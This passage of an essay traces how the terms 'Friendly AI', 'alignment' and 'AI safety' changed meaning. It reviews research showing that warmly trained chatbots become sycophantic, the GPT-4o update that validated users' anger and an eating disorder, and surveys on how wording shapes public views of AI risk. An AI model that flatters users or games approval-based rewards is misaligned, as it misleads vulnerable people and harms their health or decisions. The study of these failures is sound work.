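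The objections in that discussion were familiar, however. One commenter argued that nobody could prove that a machine's values are aligned with human values, because humans' values aren't aligned with each other's. Another asked why it wouldn't be enough to forbid the machine from doing anything to people or their property without permission. The answer was that almost every act does something to somebody, since even speaking makes other people hear the words. Goertzel had raised a version of the first objection against "Friendly AI", and the second was close to the rule that Yudkowsky had considered in 2001, so these people understood the claim under either name.

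The old name may not have kept all respectable researchers away. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook cited Yudkowsky and explicitly discussed "friendly AI", so the phrase had evidently not deterred Russell. But he is one person, and researchers who dismissed the phrase would have had no reason to write about it.

### Good outcomes, good motives or obedience

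Bensinger also recalled that Russell and MIRI had understood "Friendly AI" differently and kept their separate meanings when they adopted "alignment", a difference that came to light only gradually. Russell had used the motivation sense, in which a friendly AI has good goals and defers to people. MIRI, he said, had meant getting good results by any method that worked, including confining the AI or limiting what it could do.

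Bensinger's account of MIRI is a little too tidy. MIRI's research agenda of December 2014 defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". That definition concerns the system's motives at least as much as its results, as did the definition Yudkowsky and colleagues gave in 2010. By July 2016 MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", who might not want what is good for everyone else. Bensinger asked readers to take his history "with a grain of salt". His colleague Nate Soares had skimmed it and said that it didn't quite match his own recollections, "but maybe it's better than nothing".

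Paul Christiano, another researcher, proposed the narrowest of these meanings in April 2018. He called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, when he prefers oranges. She is mistaken but aligned, because she was trying to give him what he wanted. Learning that he prefers oranges would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. Christiano even allowed that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by accident.

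The town water system shows how much the three meanings differ. Suppose the mayor orders it to cut off a district that voted against her, and it willingly complies. It is aligned with its operator in Christiano's sense, but the outcome is bad and nobody would call its goal beneficial. Now suppose the town has a different system whose only goal is to pump as much water as possible, but its engineers have restricted it to suggesting settings, which they check. The town gets clean water. Someone who cares about outcomes can count this as a success, at least while the restriction holds, but the system is not aligned in Russell's sense or Christiano's.

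Christiano had a good reason for drawing the line where he did, since the remaining mistakes of an AI that is trying to help are probably less likely to cause human extinction than those of an AI that isn't. Rohin Shah, who started the newsletter, found it useful to ask first how to make an AI that tries to do what people want, and then how to make it competent enough to succeed. He thought the first question contained the major and urgent difficulty.

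Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had discussed these subjects with Yudkowsky for years, was less happy with the division. He worried about an aligned AI that gives people new powers faster than their moral judgement can develop, or that finds an argument which is wrong but irresistible. Under Christiano's definition, these dangers are matters of "competence", which may make them look less urgent. Dai also expected confusion. If Christiano said that alignment was the most urgent problem in the world, a listener who knew MIRI's usage would think he meant the broader problem. Dai thought the broader sense had come first and should have priority. Christiano replied that MIRI's definition of December 2014 was basically the same as his.

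He did agree that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. Both men were experts on the subject, and neither thought "alignment" meant making robots polite. But Dai had to ask what Christiano meant, just as ChrisHallquist had to ask about "Friendly AI" in 2012.

Meanwhile, MIRI was narrowing its own ambitions. Bensinger recalled that the rise of deep learning, in which engineers train a large network instead of writing out its rules, convinced the institute that extrapolated volition was unrealistic for a first powerful AI. MIRI began to use "alignment" to mean something closer to being able to aim an AI at all. Its test problem was to have an AI produce two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, without anything strange or destructive happening on the way. This task doesn't require a theory of the good, but it is hard to ensure that the AI won't do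 something like take over every laboratory on Earth to complete it.

Bensinger proposed that people admit the word covers three overlapping efforts: getting an AI to try to help its user, getting it to perform a few extremely hard tasks safely, and getting it to work out how to make the whole future good. He recommended finding better names for the last two.

### Aimability and goalcraft

In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, Roko proposed replacing the word "alignment" with two new terms. "Aimability" means making AI systems that do what their makers or users intend, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals for them that lead to the best outcomes. He had run polls on Twitter and found people fairly evenly divided over which of these "alignment" meant. His followers were not a random sample, but they were probably more familiar with the subject than most people,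 so the result is still some evidence of confusion.

Roko compared the situation to a university that put car engine designers and satellite navigation programmers in the same department and called it "Gud Car Studies". An engineer can improve an engine without knowing where the driver wants to go. In his view, almost everyone who said they worked on alignment was working on the engine, because they could show an improvement on a measurable task and publish a paper. People heard "aligned" as "good", so few noticed that hardly anybody was working on the destination, which he feared extremists would eventually choose.

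He traced the neglect to the mailing list where Yudkowsky had discouraged speculation about life after the singularity. Yet in 2004 Yudkowsky had drawn almost the same distinction as Roko, using "Friendliness" for the end and "FAI theory" for the means. Both terms fell out of use along with the phrase "Friendly AI".

Aiming an AI and choosing its goals may be hard to separate. An AI that fetches strawberries without doing anything destructive must know a lot about what people consider destructive. If its makers have to teach it that before they can aim it safely at anything, then some goalcraft is part of aiming. Roko's terms are still useful for the mayor who cuts off the water, because her system is perfectly aimable and better engineering would only help her cut it off faster.

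### Complaints about the new names

Jones (2024), in *What is AI alignment?*, an article for students on a BlueDot Impact course, warned that alignment had many competing definitions. He chose one like Christiano's, which defines alignment as making AI systems try to do what their creators intend. His examples of failure included image generators that reinforce stereotypes and others that produce unrealistically diverse pictures. These faults are real, but far less severe than a superintelligence using people's atoms for another purpose.

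David Krueger, a researcher who worries that AI could cause human extinction, describes this widening in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He wrote that people in his field took up "AI safety" around 2015 partly to gain respectability, by including ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This seems to have worked, but a colleague could then call himself an AI safety researcher without working on extinction. Others therefore introduced "existential safety" to recover the original meaning. More recently, Krueger thinks, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have tied "AI safety" to left-wing politics to dismiss it, and some people have switched to "AI security".

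Krueger quoted a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Five years earlier, Krueger remarked, the same person might have said the opposite. "Alignment" had become the more respectable name, although both names referred to the same danger. The researcher was dismissing "safety", one of the names Muehlhauser had recommended to prevent such dismissal.

Krueger considers "alignment" the more dangerous word. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he says that most AI researchers thought the alignment problem was silly or unreal until GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if a user listed other fruits with their translations, then typed "apple" and left its translation blank. But it did not follow instructions, because its makers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Alignment techniques turned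 the model into a product that anyone could use, and researchers who had dismissed the problem then took it up almost overnight.

If he is right, people whom neither name had persuaded changed their minds because of a working machine. The meaning of "alignment" also changed. It had meant getting AI systems to want to do what people want, but researchers began to use it for getting language models to do what people want. These aims differ, because a model may fail at a task through lack of skill, and a model that lacks good motives may still perform well.

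Krueger's most serious complaint is about assurance, his term for a way to tell whether alignment has succeeded. A developer who announces that a model is "very aligned" usually means that it seems so to the developer. Nobody writes the model's goals in its code, so nobody can look them up. He adds that people say "solve alignment" as if a system were either aligned or not, although every existing system sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour would be acceptable in a far more capable one. A perfectly aligned AI might also serve a company that cares only about profit, which was Hibbard's worry in 2003. Krueger thinks all these confusions make the situation look better than it is.

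A more sceptical essay in Reboot, an online magazine about technology, similarly argues that those who say they are preventing human extinction are in practice "building a product that people will pay for". The two aims can overlap, since customers don't want a model that ignores them. But customer satisfaction is a poor test of how a system would behave if it no longer depended on customers, and the word "alignment" is used for both aims without showing which one the speaker means.

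In *AI Safety, Explained*, Émile Torres (2026) makes a more hostile criticism, arguing that the friendly-sounding word "safety" conceals what the field's founders meant it to do. On this account, Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a future in which vast numbers of digital "posthumans" live among the stars. The founders then defined alignment as ensuring that a superintelligence doesn't cause such a catastrophe, so Torres infers that an aligned AI is one that brings this future about. Torres regards that aim as broadly in favour of human extinction, because posthumans would replace people.

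Torres's conclusion follows from the definitions, but not everyone accepts them. Yudkowsky did hope for what he called a "glorious transhumanist future", but Christiano's definition is about helping an operator and has nothing to do with posthumans. Krueger uses "existential risk" to mean the destruction of the world and, more specifically, human extinction. Someone can work on either problem hoping that people will go on living much as they do now. Torres has a stronger case on the narrower point that "safe" leaves out whose idea of a good future the machine will serve. Eugene Leitl made the same objection to "Friendly" in October 2000, and it still applies to the third name, "alignment".

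One reader, commenting on Krueger's account of "AI safety", called "friendliness" the best term and asked others to take an ant's point of view. The reader argued that an ant has no reason to care how well a human's goals are aligned with its own, as long as the human is friendly to ants. It also wouldn't make sense to speak of a "safe human", because someone that much more powerful can always step on the ant.

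The comparison shows the difference in power, which "alignment" obscures, and why kindness would matter. But the commenter prefers "friendliness" because it refers to "a disposition, as well as an active, conscious choice to be benevolent". Yudkowsky's 2001 definition required neither a benevolent disposition nor consciousness. So even a reader who had thought about the subject and liked the phrase understood it in a sense that Yudkowsky had tried to exclude. Even a friendly human might pour concrete over an ants' nest without noticing it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared than someone deliberately stamping on the ants.

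### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The company organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says the revision reflects the company's work on "value alignment", which aims for models that can apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human intent.

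This one aim combines meanings that Russell, MIRI and Christiano had separated. Faithfulness to intent is close to Christiano's definition, and OpenAI calls it the foundation. Harm minimisation concerns outcomes, including outcomes for people who don't use the model. The two would conflict over the mayor's order to cut off the water, so the document also needs rules about which considerations take priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that few people would disagree with any of the five values, but that they often conflict.

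In the new text, OpenAI also takes a position on the question behind extrapolated volition. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. In Yudkowsky's example from 2004, a model following this guidance would tell Fred that the diamond is in box B and let him choose. Usually he would choose B, so this approach and extrapolated volition would both give him the diamond. They differ when he insists on box A, or when the question is what humanity will want in a thousand years and there is nobody to ask.

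Mowshowitz regretted one of the deletions. Earlier versions had told the models to love humanity and had mentioned kindness, but OpenAI removed both when it retired what it described as detailed style guidance. He wanted love of humanity given more weight, and objected that it "is not a 'style' to then retire".

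## Friendly chatbots: the ordinary meaning in 2025 and 2026

When journalists wrote about "friendly" AI in the spring of 2026, they meant chatbots with a warm manner, the subject of a study that Oxford researchers had just published. They used the word in its everyday sense, as they might to describe a shop assistant.

Ten headlines and official statements, nine of them from 2026, illustrate current usage. They are not a representative count, since anyone who searches for stories about friendly chatbots will find some.

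Seven of the ten sources concern a chatbot's manner, but five of those cover the same Oxford study. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) and The Guardian's *Friendly AI Chatbots More Likely to Support Conspiracy Theories, Study Finds* (2026) both appeared on 29 April. Çıtak's *Oxford study links friendly chatbots to higher error rates* (2026) appeared the next day on Dataconomy, a technology site. PCWorld's *Oxford study* (2026), published on 1 May, put "friendly" in inverted commas. A weather site's undated article, also called *Oxford study*, has the subtitle "Friendly AI makes errors to stay on your good side". The other two sources describe a warm manner without using the word "friendly". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, described ChatGPT's default personality as "useful, supportive, and respectful", and CNA's *AI can be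 more comforting than a person* appeared on 4 October 2026.

The remaining three are about companionship. In *I'm A Boomer, My Best Friend Is A Chatbot* (9 August), Duarte (2026) describes the moral dilemma this friendship caused her. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick warns readers not to be seduced. *AI as a friend* (van der Ceelen, 5 November 2026) asks whether an AI friend is a helpful tool or a bad influence. It also uses "child-friendly AI", in which "friendly" means "suitable for".

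None of the ten uses the phrase in Yudkowsky's sense. The weather site's subtitle looks as if it might, because it starts with the phrase and so capitalises "Friendly", as he did. A reader who knew only his definition would find the subtitle baffling, while one who knew only the news stories could misunderstand a speech about the need for Friendly AI and object that friendly AI is less accurate.

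### What warmth does to accuracy

Developers increasingly train chatbots to have a personality. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic", that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users, and that services such as Replika design theirs for friendship and romance. The paper examines whether a warmer tone makes a model's answers less accurate.

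They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead people to infer that it has good intentions. This helps explain why people easily confuse the manner sense of "friendly" with the motivation sense, since they treat a stranger's manner as evidence of his intentions. But a developer can try to change only a program's manner, as the researchers did.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment using 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each of the chatbot's answers more warmly. They instructed it to express empathy, say "we", write as if to "a trusted friend" and leave every fact unchanged. They then trained GPT-4o itself and four models that anyone can download, including two sizes of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten answers.

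The researchers tested each model before and after training it to be warm, using trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the models and conditions where the effect was largest. On average, the warm models still got most plain questions right.

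The gap between the warm models and the originals also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

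In the researchers' illustration, someone feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels that way and agrees. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model affirms a user's beliefs whether or not they are true. Such mistakes could be serious in medicine. Most models say that coughing won't stop a heart attack, but according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

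Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether retraining had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but errors still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

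In the most informative check, the researchers retrained the three largest models on the same conversations, but with the answers in a cold, concise style. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, doubt that warmth is the root cause. They retrained three small models on nearly 16,000 conversations of the same kind, but left ChatGPT's original answers unchanged. The models often got worse by as much as when they were trained on warm answers. On common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. The researchers attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

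The two findings may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues tried the cold style only on larger models, and only their smallest model lost general knowledge. Training on these chats might harm small models whatever the tone, and larger ones mainly when the tone is warm. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of 13 downloadable models, also suggests that the effect depends on the model. An agreeable character made some of them more sycophantic but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. Ibrahim and colleagues moved from a preprint title in which warmth "makes" models less reliable to a more cautious final title in which it "can reduce" accuracy.

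Warmth can also affect the person reading the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that got half of them wrong. For example, it said that a country first recognised internet access as a human right in 2000, when the correct year was 2009. Although participants could look up anything they liked, they agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. A warm model may therefore make more mistakes and have users who are less likely to catch them.

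### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and on the 28th it began to withdraw the update. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had aimed to please people by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

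OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which each answer gets a score that combines measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his savings into a café that will probably fail. A frank answer scores 80 out of 100 for quality but only 50 for approval, because many users don't like hearing bad news. A flattering answer scores 80 for approval and 70 for quality, because the grader notices only some of what is wrong with it. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 77 to 71. If it counts for four tenths, the flattering answer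 wins by 74 to 68, and the model learns to flatter although nobody told it to. The man clicks thumbs up immediately, so his feedback doesn't reflect the loss of his savings a year later.

Yudkowsky had raised much the same objection to Hibbard's plan to reward a machine for human smiles, though he was worried about a machine powerful enough to manufacture them.

OpenAI missed the problem in testing partly because its tests also relied on users' approval. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call". It decided to let problems with a model's personality block a release.

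Chatbots continued to flatter users after that update. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

A general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation for this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better. In one collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

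Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other possible sources of sycophancy. Developers often use a second model to grade answers, and the researchers told such graders to value qualities they had picked as likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness. A small model trained on those grades wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than one whose grader played the same qualities down. In a separate test of 14 models, the models wrongly agreed about 7 points more often when a profile of the user came just before the question.

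Ratings given after one conversation can also mislead developers about what people will like later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for a few minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it sought a relationship with some people, for example by joking and confiding in them, and kept its distance from others. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. They did not find those versions more helpful, and a month of using them produced no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. Yet people who had talked to them felt sadder when conversations ended.

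### Friendly in manner, harmful in effect

The warm models and the withdrawn version of GPT-4o are real examples of the same mismatch as the hypothetical water system that chats with residents while it drains their aquifer. These chatbots were friendly in the everyday sense, but the changes that made them more agreeable also made some of their answers worse. The cold models are closer to the curt system in the next town, since they lost the pleasant tone but mostly kept or improved their accuracy.

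A wrong trivia answer does much less harm than a dry aquifer, but people also rely on chatbots when they are vulnerable. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, amid concern that AI models prioritise engagement over users' safety.

It is harder to say whether the warm models were friendly in the motivation sense. Ibrahim and colleagues defined sycophancy by what a model writes, so they could measure it without assuming the model intends to flatter anyone. If a model tells a sad man the Earth is flat, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model has something like a goal of pleasing him or has learned from human conversations that people avoid contradicting someone who is upset.

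The affirmations about hunger raise a different problem, because ChatGPT gave the user what they had asked for. Yudkowsky's 2001 version of Friendliness, which relied heavily on consent and requests, might have allowed this. Under his 2004 version, the response would have depended on what someone with a real eating disorder would want if she knew more and thought more clearly, which would probably not be praise for going hungry.

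### The case for a warm manner

Warmth does help some people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Only those who had wanted an AI rated its support above a person's. The human listeners were strangers taking part in the study, not friends or counsellors. A possible drawback is that people who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, whichever they had originally wanted. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans when the conversations turned personal.

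A warm manner might also help people act on good advice. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of a chatbot that coached them to exercise. Over six weeks, the participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more useful, but their daily steps increased more with the more empathetic versions. Thirteen people are too few to establish this effect. If a larger trial confirmed it, warmth would be helping people exercise more even when they hadn't noticed it.

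Manner is also part of how one treats a person. A doctor who delivers a correct diagnosis with contempt has treated the patient badly, even if the patient recovers. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. If coldness hurts people, even someone who judges an AI only by its effects has a reason to care about its manner. Mowshowitz made a related point when he objected to OpenAI's treating love of humanity as a matter of style.

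Researchers have looked for ways to make models both warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tried matching the tone to the subject, making the model direct for mathematics, firm with false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test designed to make Llama side with the user, it avoided doing so in only 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%.

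Ordinary conversations with a more recent model look better, though the two measures aren't comparable. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic, which had used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On those two subjects, a user has few ways to tell that the model was only being agreeable.

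## Experiments on whether wording changes what people think of AI

No known experiment has tested how people react to the phrase "Friendly AI". The people who gave it up relied on impressions, such as one man's fear of using it with British officials, and on a poll in which LessWrong's readers guessed what outsiders would like. They may have been right, but people often misjudge how the public will react to a name.

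Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed opinions of ideas linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others. It also asked users of Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, to forecast six of the results. They gave a 72% chance that British people would like "effective giving" more than "AI safety", but British people preferred AI safety. Based on their own odds, the bettors should have got about four of the six right, but they got two. Six questions are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason to rely on experiments rather than guesses.

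Researchers have run experiments on related wording, though they measured different things, and evidence about confusion isn't evidence about scepticism or dismissal.

### What a name leads people to expect

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten names for a system that makes decisions or helps people make them. The names included "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". Participants saw the name without a description and rated how far they agreed with statements about the system, such as that it was complex.

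The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 36% of the variation in how clearly people could picture it. Some of this is unsurprising, since people have seen computers but not algorithms. The name accounted for less of the variation in how competent (18%), humanlike (14%), controllable (14%) and complex (11%) the system seemed. When participants compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather, the name made no significant difference.

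In a second study, 622 people read about a system that either assigned maintenance jobs to a factory worker or judged a call-centre worker's performance from recordings. Each description gave the system one of six names or replaced it with a human manager. Depending on the name, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale when the system judged performance, and from 4.60 to 5.28 when it assigned jobs. The task therefore mattered more than the name. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for judging performance and the worst for assigning jobs, which suggests that no name is best for every task.

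Langer and colleagues think such effects may shrink when people learn more about the system. If so, "Friendly AI" would mislead people most in a headline or the title of a talk, and least in a long paper that defines it. But all ten names tested in the study referred to a machine rather than a field of research, and none contained a word as warm as "friendly".

Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 Americans into three groups and asked them to rate how much they liked various ideas. One group saw only the names, one saw only short descriptions, and one saw both. People liked most of the names less when they saw them alone, apparently because more people gave a neutral answer. The exceptions were "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action", which sound pleasant and seem to need no explanation.

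"Friendly AI" would probably be another exception, so a high rating would show that people liked the phrase but not that they understood it.

The same survey shows how to tell a bad name from an unpopular idea. "Longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, did badly as a name, as a description and as both together, so a new name would probably not have made people like it. If people disliked the name "Friendly AI" but liked a description of the same work, the name would be a more likely cause of the dislike than the idea.

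Results like these can vary between surveys. In Rethink's British survey of about 1,200 people, AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7 and longtermism 4.75. But a contributor to *Long termism vs existential risk*, an online discussion, cites earlier tests by Rethink in which longtermism was received about as well as existential risk, while AI risk "doesn't do great". The messages and the audiences differed, so it is hard to say why the results did. In the discussion below *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, the researchers acknowledge a limit of the British survey. Each person rated several ideas side by side, whereas someone who hears a talk on Friendly AI usually hears only one name.

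"AI alignment", the term that replaced "friendly AI", also needs explaining. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 47% said they knew the "AI alignment problem" well or fairly well. Experts who have barely heard of alignment are less likely to confuse it with politeness than they would be with "friendly AI", but they may not know what it means.

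### Belief in the danger

People normally use "friendly" of other people and animals, so calling AI "friendly" describes it in humanlike terms. To test whether such descriptions change what people think of AI, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages to read about either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos. Each text came in two versions. For example, people who read about language models were told either that nobody fully understands how these models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

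The humanlike wording made little or no difference. Across the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their opinion of AI's effect on society became clearly worse. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but the questions about testing were different after the reading, which may explain part of the change. The results were inconclusive about whether the articles changed their views on humans losing control of AI, the question closest to Friendly AI. Even several pages of explicit warnings may do little to persuade people of that danger.

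Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found no overall effect of wording on judgements of AI products. In one, Dorsch and Deroy labelled the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable", which may be the nearest anyone has come to testing "friendly". Together, these results make it unlikely that one warm word in a long article greatly changes a reader's opinion of AI. But Hou and colleagues changed the style of a text without changing its apparent subject. The word "friendly" can lead a reader to think an article about catastrophe is about manners, and they did not measure that kind of mistake.

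The content of a message also had a modest effect in a much larger study. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

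The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. This difference was just short of significance after the same correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that such talk could still divert funding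 or regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals can't detect.

Reading a few lines about the danger of AI can shift people's beliefs slightly. A name like "Friendly AI" would prevent that shift if it led people to skip or misread those lines. The experiments don't show whether any name does this, because the groups read about different subjects.

Some people disagree with warnings about AI even when the wording is hard to misunderstand. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, often climate change. This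 group seems to have understood the statement, and renaming the research would not make them give it higher priority.

### What campaigners have tested

Organisations that want more regulation of AI have also tested messages, usually to find out which would move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of the six themes.

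Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't establish this because it only ranks messages against each other. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have persuaded most people to sign a petition.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that extinction was among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two look opposed, because someone may think extinction is the best reason not to build such a machine and still be more likely to write to their representative about their job.

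The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and found support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions. "Mandatory pre-release safety testing" got 71% and "federal national-security testing" got 59%. The two proposals differ in substance as well as wording, so the 12-point gap does not measure the effect of the word "safety".

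Another part of the survey varied only the alternative to a proposal. Support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but 38% when it was to allow them with safeguards. The phrase "Friendly AI" also implies an alternative, unfriendly AI, and people who say they want Friendly AI may only be rejecting that alternative.

A pleasant name might also reassure people whom its users meant to alarm. In an experiment on 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic about it and less supportive of regulation. But those messages made claims about the environment, and the single adjective "friendly" would presumably have less effect.

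### Whether people listen to the speaker

There is much less evidence about whether wording affects a speaker's credibility. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which liberal and conservative Americans reacted to scripts about the risks of AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

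For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. Engagious also added an admission to the script that the danger sounded like science fiction. Because Engagious made both changes at once and did not assign participants to the scripts at random, it is impossible to know how much each change contributed. If the admission helped, a speaker on Friendly AI might also benefit from saying at the start that the name sounds odd.

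People sometimes mock an idea and still listen to arguments about it. When Hoes announced her results on social media, she called existential risk "sci-fi doom", yet she had taken the subject seriously enough to run three experiments on it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepted her finding but called her phrase "totally inappropriate". To find out whether a name makes people stop listening, researchers would have to look at what people do after hearing it, as well as how they talk.

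### How to test the phrase itself

A direct test would give everyone the same paragraph and change only the name in it. The paragraph might read:

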